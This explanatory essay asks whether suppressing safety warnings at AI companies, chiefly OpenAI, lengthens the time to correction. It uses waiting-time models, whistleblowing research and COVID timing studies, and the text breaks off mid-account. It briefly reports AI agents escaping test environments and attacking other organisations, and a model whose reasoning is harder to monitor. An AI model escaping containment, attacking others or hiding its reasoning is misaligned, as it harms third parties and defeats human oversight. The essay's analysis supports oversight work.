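# Does suppressing early warnings delay corrections in AI governance?

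## What suppressing a warning means, and who can do it

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions and company procedures that control how developers build, test and release artificial intelligence. Much of it depends on information that few people hold. Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, develop the most capable general-purpose models and test them before release, so their staff are often the first to notice that a model behaves dangerously or that a safeguard does not work. Outsiders see much less. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, described "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry.

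A *warning* here is information from a person, a test or an incident that a system or practice may cause serious harm. A *correction* is a change that removes or reduces the danger, such as a fix, a pause in training, a withdrawn release or a new rule. The *correction delay* is the time from the first warning to the correction. Someone with authority *suppresses* a warning by keeping it from people who could act on it, or by punishing or deterring its sender.

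People who say that suppressing warnings makes AI more dangerous are usually making three claims, and evidence for one does little to support the others.

The delay claim, that suppression lengthens the correction delay, is not true by definition. If a manager blocks one report and a second engineer finds the same fault a week later, the company loses a week at most.

The damage claim is that the longer delay makes the eventual failure larger. For this to be true, the number of users, the model's abilities, or its access to other computers must grow while the fault remains. A fault in a tool that nobody uses can go uncorrected for a year without causing damage.

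The silence claim is that repeated suppression makes the next warning less likely, because colleagues learn what happens to people who speak up. Management researchers call the result organisational silence. The claim can hold even when the suppressed warning was mistaken, since an employee who sees a colleague suffer for a false alarm may keep a valid warning to herself.

### Suppression, filtering, neglect and quiet repair

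Suppose an engineer at an AI company works on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods. She discovers that the software monitoring them stops recording after six hours, and she writes to her manager. Four things might happen next.

Because the release is two weeks away, the manager might suppress the warning by telling her to delete the message and keep the matter out of the test report.

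He might look into the warning and find that no scheduled test runs longer than four hours. He writes that reason down, doesn't pass the warning on, and tells her she can take it to the company's safety reviewers if she disagrees. This is *filtering*: assessing a warning and not passing it on, with a recorded reason and a way to appeal.

He might forward the message to a director, who reads it and does nothing. This is *neglect*, which means receiving a warning and neither acting on it nor hiding it. The email stays in the archive, and anyone who asks can read it.

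Or he might have a colleague patch the software that afternoon, after which none of them mentions it again. That is a quiet repair.

Suppression and filtering both leave the director uninformed, but filtering leaves a record and a way to appeal. Somebody can then discover six months later, when the tests run for eight hours, that the manager's reason no longer holds. The distinction does not depend on motive. A manager who sincerely thinks the fault is trivial, and drops it without a note or a way to appeal, has suppressed the warning in the sense used here.

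A company that neglects a warning can still learn. But neglect can become what sociologists call normalization of deviance, where people come to accept a known fault because nothing has gone wrong yet. Quiet repair has the shortest correction delay of the four, but another team may still run the same software with the same defect, and nobody checks which of last year's tests went unmonitored after the sixth hour. If the manager also orders his staff not to tell the other team, he has suppressed a warning about that team's software, even though he fixed his own.

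Journalists and critics often use "suppressed" for all of these, and the difference matters when reading the news. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried in The Straits Times, reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives about weak security around the company's models. Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time. Months later, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. On those facts this was neglect, because the warning reached people with the power to act and they carried on.

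### The path inside a company

OpenAI is a convenient case for tracing how a warning moves through a company because it has published its procedure for judging dangerous capabilities. The main text is the *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2026, OpenAI still described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that by August the company was revising it, so some of the details below may have changed.

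The researcher who tests a new model is the first person who can suppress a warning. She can choose not to write it down, and no one else would know. If she does write it down, her finding should go into a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results and any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to interpret them. Whoever compiles the report decides what is noteworthy. At this stage, a manager can leave a finding out, soften its wording, keep asking for more tests until the release date has passed, or move the researcher to other work.

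A researcher at OpenAI can go around the person who edits her findings. Under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or a concern about how the company applies it, and the company commits to tracking and investigating these reports. Employees can also ask for a summary of the test results and the resulting recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. A researcher can use that summary to check whether her finding was kept.

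The report goes to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company that reviews evidence of danger and recommends what to do about it. The group can stop a warning by ruling that a model falls outside the framework, or by finding that the model has not reached a dangerous level of capability and recommending no further action. It can also ask for a "deep dive", a more thorough investigation that the evidence may call for but that takes longer. OpenAI has committed to documenting the reports made to the group and the group's decisions and reasoning, so a warning that stops here should leave a record, as filtering requires.

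The framework's scope also excludes some warnings. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The three areas tracked most closely are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. The engineer with the six-hour monitoring fault might struggle to show that her problem falls within that scope, and would then depend on her manager or another channel.

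Executives have more means of stopping a warning than anyone below them. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to release a model and whether to accept the risk that remains. Executives also appoint the members of the advisory group for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can decide without the group taking part, and the framework denies it any power to "filibuster". An executive who dislikes a recommendation can reject it, act before it arrives, or appoint someone else next year. An executive who reads the recommendation and accepts the risk has neglected the warning in the sense used here, perhaps for good reasons, but has not suppressed it. It becomes suppression if the executive then keeps the matter from the board.

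A board safety committee is a small group of directors who oversee safety on behalf of the full board, which is legally responsible for the company. OpenAI announced its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. Later that year, it said the committee would become independent under Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI (2025) described the committee's task as overseeing major model releases. On paper the committee is strong, because it can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse executives' decisions.

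The committee's weakness is that the company's leadership briefs it on safety evaluations, so the people whose decisions it reviews also choose much of what it hears. The directors can demand any report, but they first have to suspect that there is something to report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and again before it moves to outside customers. The conclusions of those reviews "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which leaves open how many reach either body.

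A warning that reaches the board may also fail to lead to a correction. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which relays an NDTV story based on five unnamed sources, reports that staff warned both management and the board about weak internal security before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Employees feared that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access the company's code too easily. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls. This evidence is third-hand and therefore weak. If the report is accurate, it describes another case of neglect, this time by the company's leadership.

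### Evaluators, regulators and the press

An employee whose internal warnings have no effect can take them outside the organisation. A whistleblower is a member of an organisation who reports danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, usually bypassing the normal chain of command. The recipient may be a director, but people more often associate whistleblowing with regulators or journalists.

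Since 2026, some companies have had another possible recipient of warnings, the embedded evaluator. This is an outside assessor who works inside the company with access to its staff, systems or unreleased models. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four such organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see model checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems and can talk to researchers, "based on what each evaluation needs". The company can hold a warning back at this step by defining those needs narrowly, or by using a redaction right, a contractual power to remove material from the assessor's published report.

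The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms Apollo accepted. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. So an employee who confides in an evaluator has told someone qualified to judge the danger, but the public may never hear of it. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to attest.

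A regulator can order a change, go to court, or choose forbearance, which means leaving a known problem alone in the hope that it will pass. More often it doesn't know about the problem. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that the July break-in at the software company Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations, made after the most serious of the incidents had become public. To get information to officials sooner, Bommasani and colleagues favour protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful events.

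Journalists need sources, and companies can deter sources with confidentiality rules and dismissals. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how hard such dismissals are to judge. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), three members of OpenAI's safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, alleged that the company had fired them on pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI denied the allegation and said that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information.

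This was suppression by punishment if the employees are right, or discipline over something else if OpenAI is. Even in the second case, it could produce a chilling effect, which is silence among colleagues after someone who spoke up is punished or appears to have been. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board committee and the advisory group, Korbak, Wang and Balesni claimed that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. They also said that the company was still writing its rules on contact with outsiders during the investigation, and asked it to state those rules clearly. They have an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders can't easily check whether colleagues are afraid. The request for clear rules is reasonable whichever side is right, since employees who don't know what contact is allowed will tend to avoid even some that is.

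### Why the question is hard to test

Successful suppression leaves no public record, so outsiders mostly know about cases where something later went wrong and people investigated. The Times published its account of the two employees' emails after the agents had escaped, and the Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, examine internal records of it. If the agents had not escaped, those emails would probably still be private.

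Examining only the failures can be misleading. In an invented example, a company's staff raise 200 warnings in a year, and 20 of the faults they describe end in a public failure. Investigators examine all 20 and find that managers had suppressed the warning in 10. Unless the investigators also know how many of the 200 warnings managers suppressed, they can't tell whether suppressed warnings were more likely than the others to end in failure.

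| Warnings suppressed, out of 200 | Failures among suppressed warnings | Failures among warnings passed on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 of 100 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| 20 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 180 (about 6%) |

If managers suppressed 100, suppression made no difference to the failure rate. If they suppressed 20, a suppressed warning was nine times as likely to end in failure as one that was passed on. The investigators' finding is the same in both cases, because they measured P(suppressed | failure), the share of failures preceded by a suppressed warning. To learn whether suppression is dangerous, they would have to compare P(failure | suppressed) with P(failure | passed on). Even that comparison could mislead, because managers don't suppress warnings at random. They may suppress the ones they find least credible, which would make suppression look harmless, or warnings about the problems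 that would cost most to fix, which would make it look worse than it is.

Estimates of correction delays have a similar problem. Faults fixed within days seldom make the news, so the published cases overstate the usual delay. But they also leave out faults that are still hidden, whose delays are still growing, and this understates it. Nobody can say which error is larger.

The claim about silence is even harder to check by counting reports, because a count of zero could mean that a company has few dangers or that its employees are afraid to raise concerns.

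A fair test would need a log of every warning, whether or not harm followed, with its date and how it was handled. OpenAI has committed to keeping records of its advisory group's decisions, which could supply part of the log if the company opened them to researchers. Those records would not include any warnings that managers stopped before they reached the group.

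## How blocked warnings lengthen the time to correction

Without such a log, nobody can measure how much delay blocked warnings cause at an AI company. A small mathematical model can still show what the delay depends on and when moderate blocking causes a long delay. The numbers in the model are invented for illustration. "Blocked" here covers every warning that fails to reach the next person up, whether a manager suppressed, filtered or misunderstood it.

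### Waiting for one warning to get through

Suppose a company's AI agents have one serious fault that staff keep running into. The staff send warnings about it at irregular times, averaging λ per month. Each warning must pass through k layers of people, such as a team manager, a director and a safety panel, to reach the executive who can order a correction. Each layer passes a warning on with probability q, regardless of what other layers do or what happened to earlier warnings. The executive corrects the fault as soon as one warning arrives.

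A warning has to get past every layer, so its chance of arriving is q multiplied by itself k times, or q^k. If staff send λ warnings a month, an average of λq^k arrive each month, and the mean wait for the first arrival is the inverse of that:

mean wait = 1/(λq^k)

In a simple example, a company's staff raise two warnings a month, and each must pass through three layers to reach the executive. If each layer passes on 90% of the warnings it receives, 73% reach the executive, and the mean wait for one is about 0.7 months, or three weeks. If each layer passes on half, the losses compound so that only one in eight arrives, and the mean wait is 4 months.

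Staff take half a month on average to send their first warning, and each wait includes that time. The correction delay starts with the first warning, so it averages about 0.2 months in the faster company and 3.5 months in the slower one. The gap between the two companies is still 3.3 months.

Extra layers do little damage where people pass most warnings on, and a great deal where they don't:

| Mean wait in months, at two warnings a month | 1 layer | 3 layers | 5 layers |
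|---|---|---|---|
| Each layer passes on 90% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Each layer passes on 70% | 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Each layer passes on 50% | 1.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |

Going from three layers to five adds about five days in the top row and a year in the bottom row. Staff in the slower company could match the faster company's three-week wait by sending more warnings, but they would have to send nearly twelve a month instead of two.

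Economists have long used the same multiplication to explain why large firms are hard to run. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) revisits a 1967 model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which some information is lost at every step of a hierarchy. In the paper's example, 90% of a top manager's instructions survive the first step and 95% of those survive the second, so 85.5% arrive intact. Williamson also applied this reasoning to information passed up the hierarchy. He thought the losses would occur even if everyone in the firm wanted the same thing, and he drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous person's drawing, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat.

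Two other economists, Marris and Mueller, argued that errors add up with each level rather than multiply. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a step can only damage what the earlier steps left undamaged. The two methods give similar results when losses are small. Three layers that each lose 10% lose 30% in total by addition and 27% by multiplication. But if each of the three layers loses half, addition gives an impossible total loss of 150%.

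In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1964) proposed that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that under many common conditions the distortions accumulate from level to level. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. If he was right, q is lower for warnings than for ordinary messages, whereas accidental garbling would affect both alike. Downs presented this idea as a hypothesis and gave no measurements. He was also writing about organisations whose output has no market price, which excludes profit-making firms as a whole but includes some of their departments. A safety team at an AI company plausibly qualifies, since nobody buys its findings.

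In the formula, a warning either arrives or does not, but his account also suggests that a manager can pass one on in softened form. The executive then receives "some gaps in monitoring" instead of "monitoring stops after six hours", and may reasonably do nothing.

### When each blocked warning discourages the next

In the model so far, staff report at the same rate however many warnings are blocked. The silence claim is that they report less after a warning is blocked. To add this to the model, suppose each blocked warning multiplies the later reporting rate by r. If r is 0.9, staff report at 90% of their original rate after one blocked warning and at 81% after two.

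Write p for q^k, the chance that a warning arrives. The mean wait becomes:

mean wait = (1/λ) / (1 − (1 − p)/r), provided that r is greater than 1 − p

The formula comes from adding up the gaps between warnings. The first gap averages 1/λ, which is half a month here. The second gap adds to the wait only if somebody blocked the first warning, which has probability 1 − p, and it averages 1/(λr) because staff now report less often. On average, the second gap therefore adds (1 − p)/r times as much to the wait as the first, and each later gap adds (1 − p)/r times as much as the one before it. The total is finite only if (1 − p)/r is below one.

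In the slower company, p is 1/8. Without discouragement, each gap adds 87.5% as much to the wait as the one before, and the total is the 4 months calculated earlier. If willingness falls by 10% after each failure (r = 0.9), each gap adds 97% as much as the one before, and the total reaches 18 months, more than four times as long.

At r = 0.8, each gap adds about 9% more to the mean wait than the one before, so the mean is infinite. More than half of such companies would still get a warning through within six attempts, and the sixth attempt comes after a little under six months on average. The mean is infinite because the remaining waits can be extremely long. In about 8% of companies the first nineteen warnings all fail, and by then staff report so rarely that the twentieth takes nearly three more years on average. In a real company, an accident, a journalist or a new chief executive would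 probably end such a long wait sooner.

The effect of discouragement depends on how much blocking already goes on. At the faster company, an r of 0.8 raises the mean wait by only about two days, because most warnings get through and staff are seldom discouraged by a failure. At the slower company, the mean wait becomes infinite once r falls to 0.875.

This assumes that staff find out when a warning is blocked. An engineer who wrongly believes that her manager passed on her warning may report the next fault just as readily. A single, widely known dismissal could cut reporting by far more than a fifth. Some people also try harder when they are ignored. If each blocked warning raised the reporting rate by 10%, the slower company's mean wait would fall from 4 months to 2.4 months.

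### What the extra months cost

The damage claim depends on how fast the danger grows during the wait. The exposed harm is the damage the fault would do if it caused a failure today. If the exposed harm doubles every four months, the extra 3.3 months in the slower company multiply it by 2^(3.3/4), or about 1.8.

The four-month doubling time is an assumption, loosely based on how fast AI systems have improved. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) tracks the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For models released since 2023, it estimates that this length doubled every 131 days, or slightly more than four months. A model that can complete tasks twice as long on its own may be able to do more damage, but nobody has shown that the damage doubles too. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. The extra 3.3 months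 multiply exposed harm by 1.2 if it doubles every year, and by about 10 if it doubles every month.

The figure of 1.8 also holds only for companies that wait exactly the average time. Real waits would vary, and because exposed harm grows exponentially, long waits would add far more of it than short waits would avoid. If the waits vary as the model implies and the growth never levels off, the average exposed harm at correction is about 2.9 times as large in the slower company. Most of that comes from a minority of very long waits. One company in twenty would wait more than a year, and by then the exposed harm would have grown at least eightfold.

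Epidemics show the effects of delay more clearly, because scientists can estimate how fast they grow. Johns Hopkins' *Effect of non-pharmaceutical interventions to contain COVID-19 in China* reviews a study of the country's first wave. The researchers built a simulation that divided each city's population into people who could catch the virus, people incubating it, people spreading it, and people who had recovered or been isolated. They used phone location data to estimate travel between cities. They ran the simulation with the actual dates of China's travel limits, contact restrictions and isolation of the sick, then with different dates.

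| Start of the measures | Effect on the estimated number of cases in mainland China by 29 February 2020 |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks earlier | 95% fewer |
| 2 weeks earlier | 86% fewer |
| 1 week earlier | 66% fewer |
| Actual dates | about 114,000 cases |
| 1 week later | 3 times as many |
| 2 weeks later | 7 times as many |
| 3 weeks later | 18 times as many |

A 66% reduction from one week means that cases were doubling about every four and a half days.

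The epidemics in the other rows are simulated, so they depend on the simulation's assumptions. The researchers applied the infection rate from the early Wuhan outbreak to the rest of the country and took normal travel patterns from earlier years. They could not rule out that something else, such as the weather, helped reduce cases. Johns Hopkins adds that the simulation treated every detected patient as perfectly isolated, which may exaggerate the benefit of detection. The estimated total also implies that China found more than half of all infections, so the true epidemic may have been considerably larger. China introduced its measures almost simultaneously, which makes it hard to say which of them worked. This matters less for the timing results, because those simulations shift all the measures together.

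Much of the result follows from the growth rate alone. *Joint Analysis of the Epidemic Evolution and Human Mobility*, a study of Spain's first wave, states that if early growth is constant, responding one doubling time later doubles infections, hospital admissions and deaths. *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic* reports a similar effect in England, where the first wave killed an estimated 48,600 people. Locking down a week earlier would have reduced deaths to an estimated 25,600, and locking down a week later would have raised them to an estimated 132,800, though the ranges around both estimates are wide.

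Delay can also make the correction slower. Du, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Proactive Social Distancing on COVID-19 Outbreaks in 58 Cities, China*, compared when cities introduced distancing with how quickly they contained the virus. They estimated that each day of delay in introducing distancing postponed containment by 2.4 days, with a plausible range of 1 to 3.9 days. A software fault could also take longer to fix after a delay if other teams keep building on the faulty code, because engineers then have more to undo.

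Most dangers from AI systems don't spread from person to person, and they often grow less smoothly than dangers that do. A fault in a model threatens few people before release but may reach millions on release day. A three-month delay in correcting the fault could therefore do almost no harm if the correction still comes before release, while a one-week delay that runs past the release date could do a great deal.

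### Where the result fails

A second route to the executive shortens the wait a great deal. If staff in the slower company also copy each warning to a director who passes on half of what he receives, a warning fails only if both routes fail. Its chance of arriving rises from one in eight to nine in sixteen, and the mean wait drops from 4 months to 0.9. Downs likewise wrote that duplicate channels and ways around middle management look inefficient, but that leaders need them to check how much the official channel distorts information.

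Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, compares the problem of human fallibility in organizations to building a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Moore and Shannon proved that such a machine can be made as reliable as desired by adding parts, provided each part works at least some of the time. But Sah notes that complete reliability would require infinitely many parts, at infinite cost. In an organization, each extra warning channel also adds false alarms.

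The second route helps this much only if it fails independently of the first. An executive who controls both routes can block both. At OpenAI, the company's leadership briefs the board's safety committee, so the committee is not a fully separate route.

The model also assumes that each manager decides independently on every warning, but a manager who dismissed the first warning about a fault will probably dismiss the second. This makes the wait longer than the formula gives. Suppose each of the three managers passes on either 90% or 10% of warnings about a particular fault, with equal chances, and that rate never changes. The average pass rate is still 50%, but the mean wait rises from 4 months to about 86. In one company out of eight, all three managers pass on 10% of warnings, so only one warning in a thousand gets through.

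Blocking warnings delays correction much less when the person who finds a fault can also fix it. If engineers in both companies find and repair such faults themselves after a month on average, the mean time to correction is about 0.4 months in the faster company and 0.8 in the slower one, and the gap shrinks from 3.3 months to twelve days. Engineers can fix a bug in their own team's code this way, but no engineer alone can reverse a decision to release a model too early.

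A longer wait gives the fault more time to cause a failure, so it makes one more likely even if the exposed harm is constant and the failure would be no larger. If the fault has a 5% chance of causing a failure each month, the chance of a failure before the correction is about 3% in the faster company and 17% in the slower one.

Layers of review can also improve a warning. An executive might act on 25% of raw complaints but 90% of those that come with a reviewer's analysis. If the reviewer passes on 60% of complaints, 54% lead to action instead of 25%, and the mean wait falls from 2 months to 0.9. Even if each review adds two weeks, the wait is still shorter than 2 months. OpenAI's advisory group could shorten delays this way when it asks for a deeper investigation, as long as the investigation finishes before release.

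The last assumption, that a correction follows as soon as the warning arrives, often fails. The two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about weak security got their warning through, and the tests went ahead anyway. Britain's response to COVID-19 was delayed first by poor information and later by slow action on good information. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, decision makers in early 2020 did not appreciate how far the virus had spread. Testing was scarce, and misleading assurances from the health department made matters worse. Better information might have brought action forward. By the autumn, decision makers had that information. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin a two-week lockdown until 23 October, an eighteen-day delay that a better q would not have shortened.

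## Why employees stop reporting concerns

In the waiting-time model, staff send warnings at a rate λ, which may fall each time a warning is blocked. Psychologists have studied why people withhold bad news, and economists have worked out what an employer would have to pay to hear it. Most of this work concerns ordinary offices, not AI companies.

### Reluctance, fear and futility

People dislike giving bad news even when they did not cause it and nobody will punish them. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, a consultancy's summary of the research, describes the experiment by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser (1970) that isolated this reluctance. Participants who thought they were comparing deodorants overheard that Glenn Lester should phone home at once for either very good or very bad news. When Lester walked in, nine participants in the good-news group gave him the full message straight away,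 but only two in the bad-news group did. People with bad news were more likely to tell him to phone home without saying what kind of news it was.

The counts are small, but people softened the message much as Downs expected officials to. They told Lester only that he should call, as employees might tell an executive only that there are "some gaps in monitoring".

Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to deliver bad news. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson asked people to give a test-taker his results. They took much longer to deliver bad results than good ones if they believed he could see them through a two-way mirror, but there was no difference if they believed he couldn't. This suggests that messengers mainly worry about how they look to others. If so, an anonymous channel would remove much of the reluctance, though it would not help an engineer whose manager can guess who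 wrote the report.

Employees who speak up also risk real penalties. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken (2000) used the term organisational silence for what happens when employees share a belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. New employees can pick up this belief from colleagues without ever having raised a concern. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence*, an article on their work, cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

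To find out how people decide to keep quiet, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses that they thought important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, and 23% said flatly that they were not. Most gave more than one reason for their silence, and the main consequences they expected were these:

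| Expected consequence of speaking up | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|
| A label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer" | 30% |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% |
| No effect on the problem | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

Fear and futility are different reasons, and a company can cause one without the other. Milliken and colleagues compare the decision to a weighing of expected costs and benefits, which can be written as a rule. An employee reports a danger if

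aV > C

where a is the chance that reporting leads to a correction, V is what the correction is worth to her, and C is what she expects reporting to cost her. Fear raises C and futility lowers a. Suppose an engineer would give up $20,000 to see a fault fixed. If she thinks a report has a 50% chance of working, she will accept a personal cost of up to $10,000. If she thinks the chance is 5%, she will accept only $1,000, and a month of cold treatment from her manager may feel worse than that.

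A guarantee against dismissal makes reporting safer but no more likely to lead to action, so it does nothing for someone who thinks reporting is useless. Ignoring warnings also discourages reporting. A colleague who heard that OpenAI's tests went ahead despite the two employees' emails about weak security would have learned that warnings are useless, even if nobody had punished the senders.

The table also suggests that protection from dismissal would leave much of the fear in place, since more people mentioned being labeled or damaging relationships than being punished, and no law can make colleagues keep inviting someone to meetings. The rule also leaves out emotion. Milliken and colleagues cite research in which frightened people more easily recall information that fits their fear, so they may overestimate the danger of speaking.

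Silence also seems to spread among people who know about the same problem. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 suggested that colleagues knew of the issue and were equally uncomfortable raising it. A manager therefore can't conclude from a team's silence that its members looked for problems and found none.

The figures are a poor guide to how common silence is elsewhere. The interviewees were part-time business students who volunteered for a study about talking to their bosses, and they mostly kept quiet about incompetent colleagues, inefficient processes and pay. A researcher who thinks a model could cause deaths probably has a much larger V, and might speak up where they did not.

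Later work suggests that employees withhold concerns partly because they feel powerless. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers, employees who felt they had little power relative to others at work were more likely to stay silent, according to NYU Stern. This matters for AI companies because the person who runs the tests is often several levels below the person who decides on the release.

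### What early bad news costs a manager

A manager who wants to hear about trouble early has to make reporting worthwhile without rewarding bad work. The economists Steven Levitt and Christopher Snyder (1997) analysed this problem in *Is No News Bad News?*

A manager hires an engineer to lead a project. Working hard would cost her the equivalent of $21,000 in effort, and the manager can't observe whether she does. The project has an 80% chance of being sound if she works hard and a 40% chance if she doesn't. A sound project always succeeds, while an unsound one succeeds 25% of the time if she worked hard and 5% of the time if she didn't. Halfway through, she learns whether the project is sound, but the manager doesn't.

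Suppose first that the manager lets every project run to the end and pays only for success. Hard work raises the employee's chance of success from 43% to 85%, so a $50,000 bonus raises her expected pay by $21,000 (0.42 × $50,000), which just repays her effort. She also loses nothing by telling him that the project is unsound, because he will let it continue anyway.

Now suppose the manager cancels every unsound project he hears about. An engineer who reports one loses her remaining 25% chance of the bonus, which is worth $12,500, so she will keep quiet unless he pays her at least that much for the warning. But an engineer who did little work can collect the $12,500 too, and her 5% chance of the bonus was worth only $2,500. Doing little work now pays better than working hard. To restore the incentive to work hard, the manager has to raise the success bonus to $70,000 and the payment for a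 warning to $17,500.

| | Every project runs to the end | Manager cancels unsound projects |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Payment for a warning | none needed | $17,500 |
| Average pay of a hard-working engineer | $42,500 | $59,500 |

Hearing bad news and acting on it costs this manager an extra $17,000 per project. One project in five is unsound, so cancelling unsound projects pays only if each cancellation saves more than $85,000. Levitt and Snyder concluded that a manager should reward bad news and commit to intervening less often than would seem best after hearing it. Engineers will stop reporting problems if they expect every honest report to end their project.

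Rewarding employees for bad news makes sense at AI companies too, but managers have less reason to hold back from intervening when the stakes are higher. If an unsafe release could do millions of dollars of damage, a threshold of $85,000 hardly matters. Managers can still avoid interventions that punish the person who reported the problem and add little safety, such as taking a project away from an engineer who reported a fault she could fix herself.

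Employers can also use pay to keep employees quiet. Guido Friebel and Sergei Guriev (2012) modelled a firm whose top managers gain from inflating its results while lower managers know the truth. The top managers buy silence by paying those subordinates well even when their divisions do badly, which weakens the subordinates' incentive to work. Andrew Call, Simi Kedia and Shivaram Rajgopal (2016) looked for something similar in American companies accused of misreporting their accounts. These companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees during the misreporting, and those that granted more were less likely to face a whistleblower's allegation. This correlation doesn't prove that the options bought anyone's silence, because fast-growing companies may grant many options and also have contented staff.

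### Equity and the right to warn

AI company employees can have much of their wealth in their employer's shares, which can discourage them from raising concerns in two ways. OpenAI's critics have focused on the one that can arise from a contract.

According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had to choose in 2024 between nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned and his freedom to criticise the company. To keep the shares, he had to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage OpenAI. He refused, and OpenAI withdrew the terms after press coverage.

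Such a clause adds as much as $2 million to C in the rule above. It counts as suppression here even if the company never enforces it, because its purpose is to deter the speaker and it applies whether or not the criticism is true. Its effect is also hidden, since a former employee who signs has promised not to say anything that would draw attention to the problem.

Even without the clause, owning shares can discourage employees from reporting concerns. If an employee holds $2 million of stock and expects her warning to cut the company's value by 5%, she expects to lose $100,000 by speaking, even if everyone welcomes the warning. But owning shares also gives her a financial reason to report a hidden danger now if she expects it to ruin the company later, at least internally, where a report is unlikely to move the share price.

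In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that whistleblower laws protected people who reported crimes but did little for those who reported dangers that were still legal. Employees have also asked for a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports whistleblowers.

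In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but also with a genuine complaint that happened to arrive in the same weeks. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, write that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Outsiders would find it about as hard to rule retaliation out.

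### The October 2026 dismissals

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had spent months on a warning about chain of thought, the notes in which a model works through a problem before acting. Reading these notes is one of the few ways to see what a model is trying to do. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, published by Understanding AI, explains why the researchers feared losing this ability. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can do more reasoning without writing anything down, partly because its design passes information through some layers of the network more than once. In its documentation for Astra, OpenAI acknowledged a substantial decrease in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

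In *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal investigation carried by Hindustan Times, Mikita Balesni describes circulating a proposal that companies should agree not to build models whose notes people can't read. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive at OpenAI. He also shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. METR had hired Greenblatt for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for that inquiry, argued inside OpenAI that METR would not get enough access.

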